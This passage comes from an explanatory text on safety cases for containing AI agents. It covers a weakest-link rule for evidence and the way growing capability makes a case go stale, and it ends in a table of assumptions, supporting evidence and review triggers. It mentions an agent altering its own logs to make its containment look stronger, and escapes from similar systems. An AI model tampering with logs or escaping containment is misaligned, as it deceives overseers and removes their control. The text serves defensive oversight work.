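The framework also includes a weakest-link rule, under which a conclusion can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. For the five assumptions at 99%, the rule sets a ceiling of 99%, but multiplying them shows that the real figure may be as low as 95%. The rule is still useful because it stops a strong proof from compensating for an untested claim elsewhere. Singh and colleagues also warn about attacks on the evidence. An agent that can alter its own logs can make the case for its containment look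 stronger than it is, so the logs need protection from the agent too.

A safety case goes out of date as AI systems become more capable. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that their abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to check them. A theorem that covers every action still holds for a stronger agent, but the evidence for its assumptions may not, because that evidence often consists of weaker agents' failures to escape. Reviewers should therefore decide in advance which events will reopen the case.

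| Assumption | Evidence that could support it | What should trigger a fresh review |
|---|---|---|
| The proof's bound covers real use | A passed unwinding assertion, an inductive proof, or a tested limit in the running program | Longer inputs or sessions, or a changed limit |
| The model matches the code and its surroundings | Comparison tests against the real system, and proofs about the stubs | A new tool or library version, or a test that contradicts the model |
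| The specification rules out the harm of concern | Independent review against a list of forbidden outcomes, with vacuity and mutation tests | A new tool, approved address or type of data, or a second agent sharing a service |
| Every outside effect passes through the checked layer | An inventory of network, file and device access, and attempts by testers to get round the layer | A new integration, or traffic that nobody can explain |
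| The running program is the verified one | A repeatable build, and comparison of the installed file with the verified file | Any change to the code, compiler or settings |
| The hardware and operating system behave as modelled | Tests on the actual processor, and measurements of timing leaks | A new processor or firmware version, or a newly published fault |
| The agent can't exploit what remains | Attacks by the strongest available AI and by experts who know the whole design | A more capable AI model, or an escape from a similar system anywhere |
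| People keep to the procedure and respond to alarms | Access records and unannounced drills | An override of a control, or an alarm that nobody answered |
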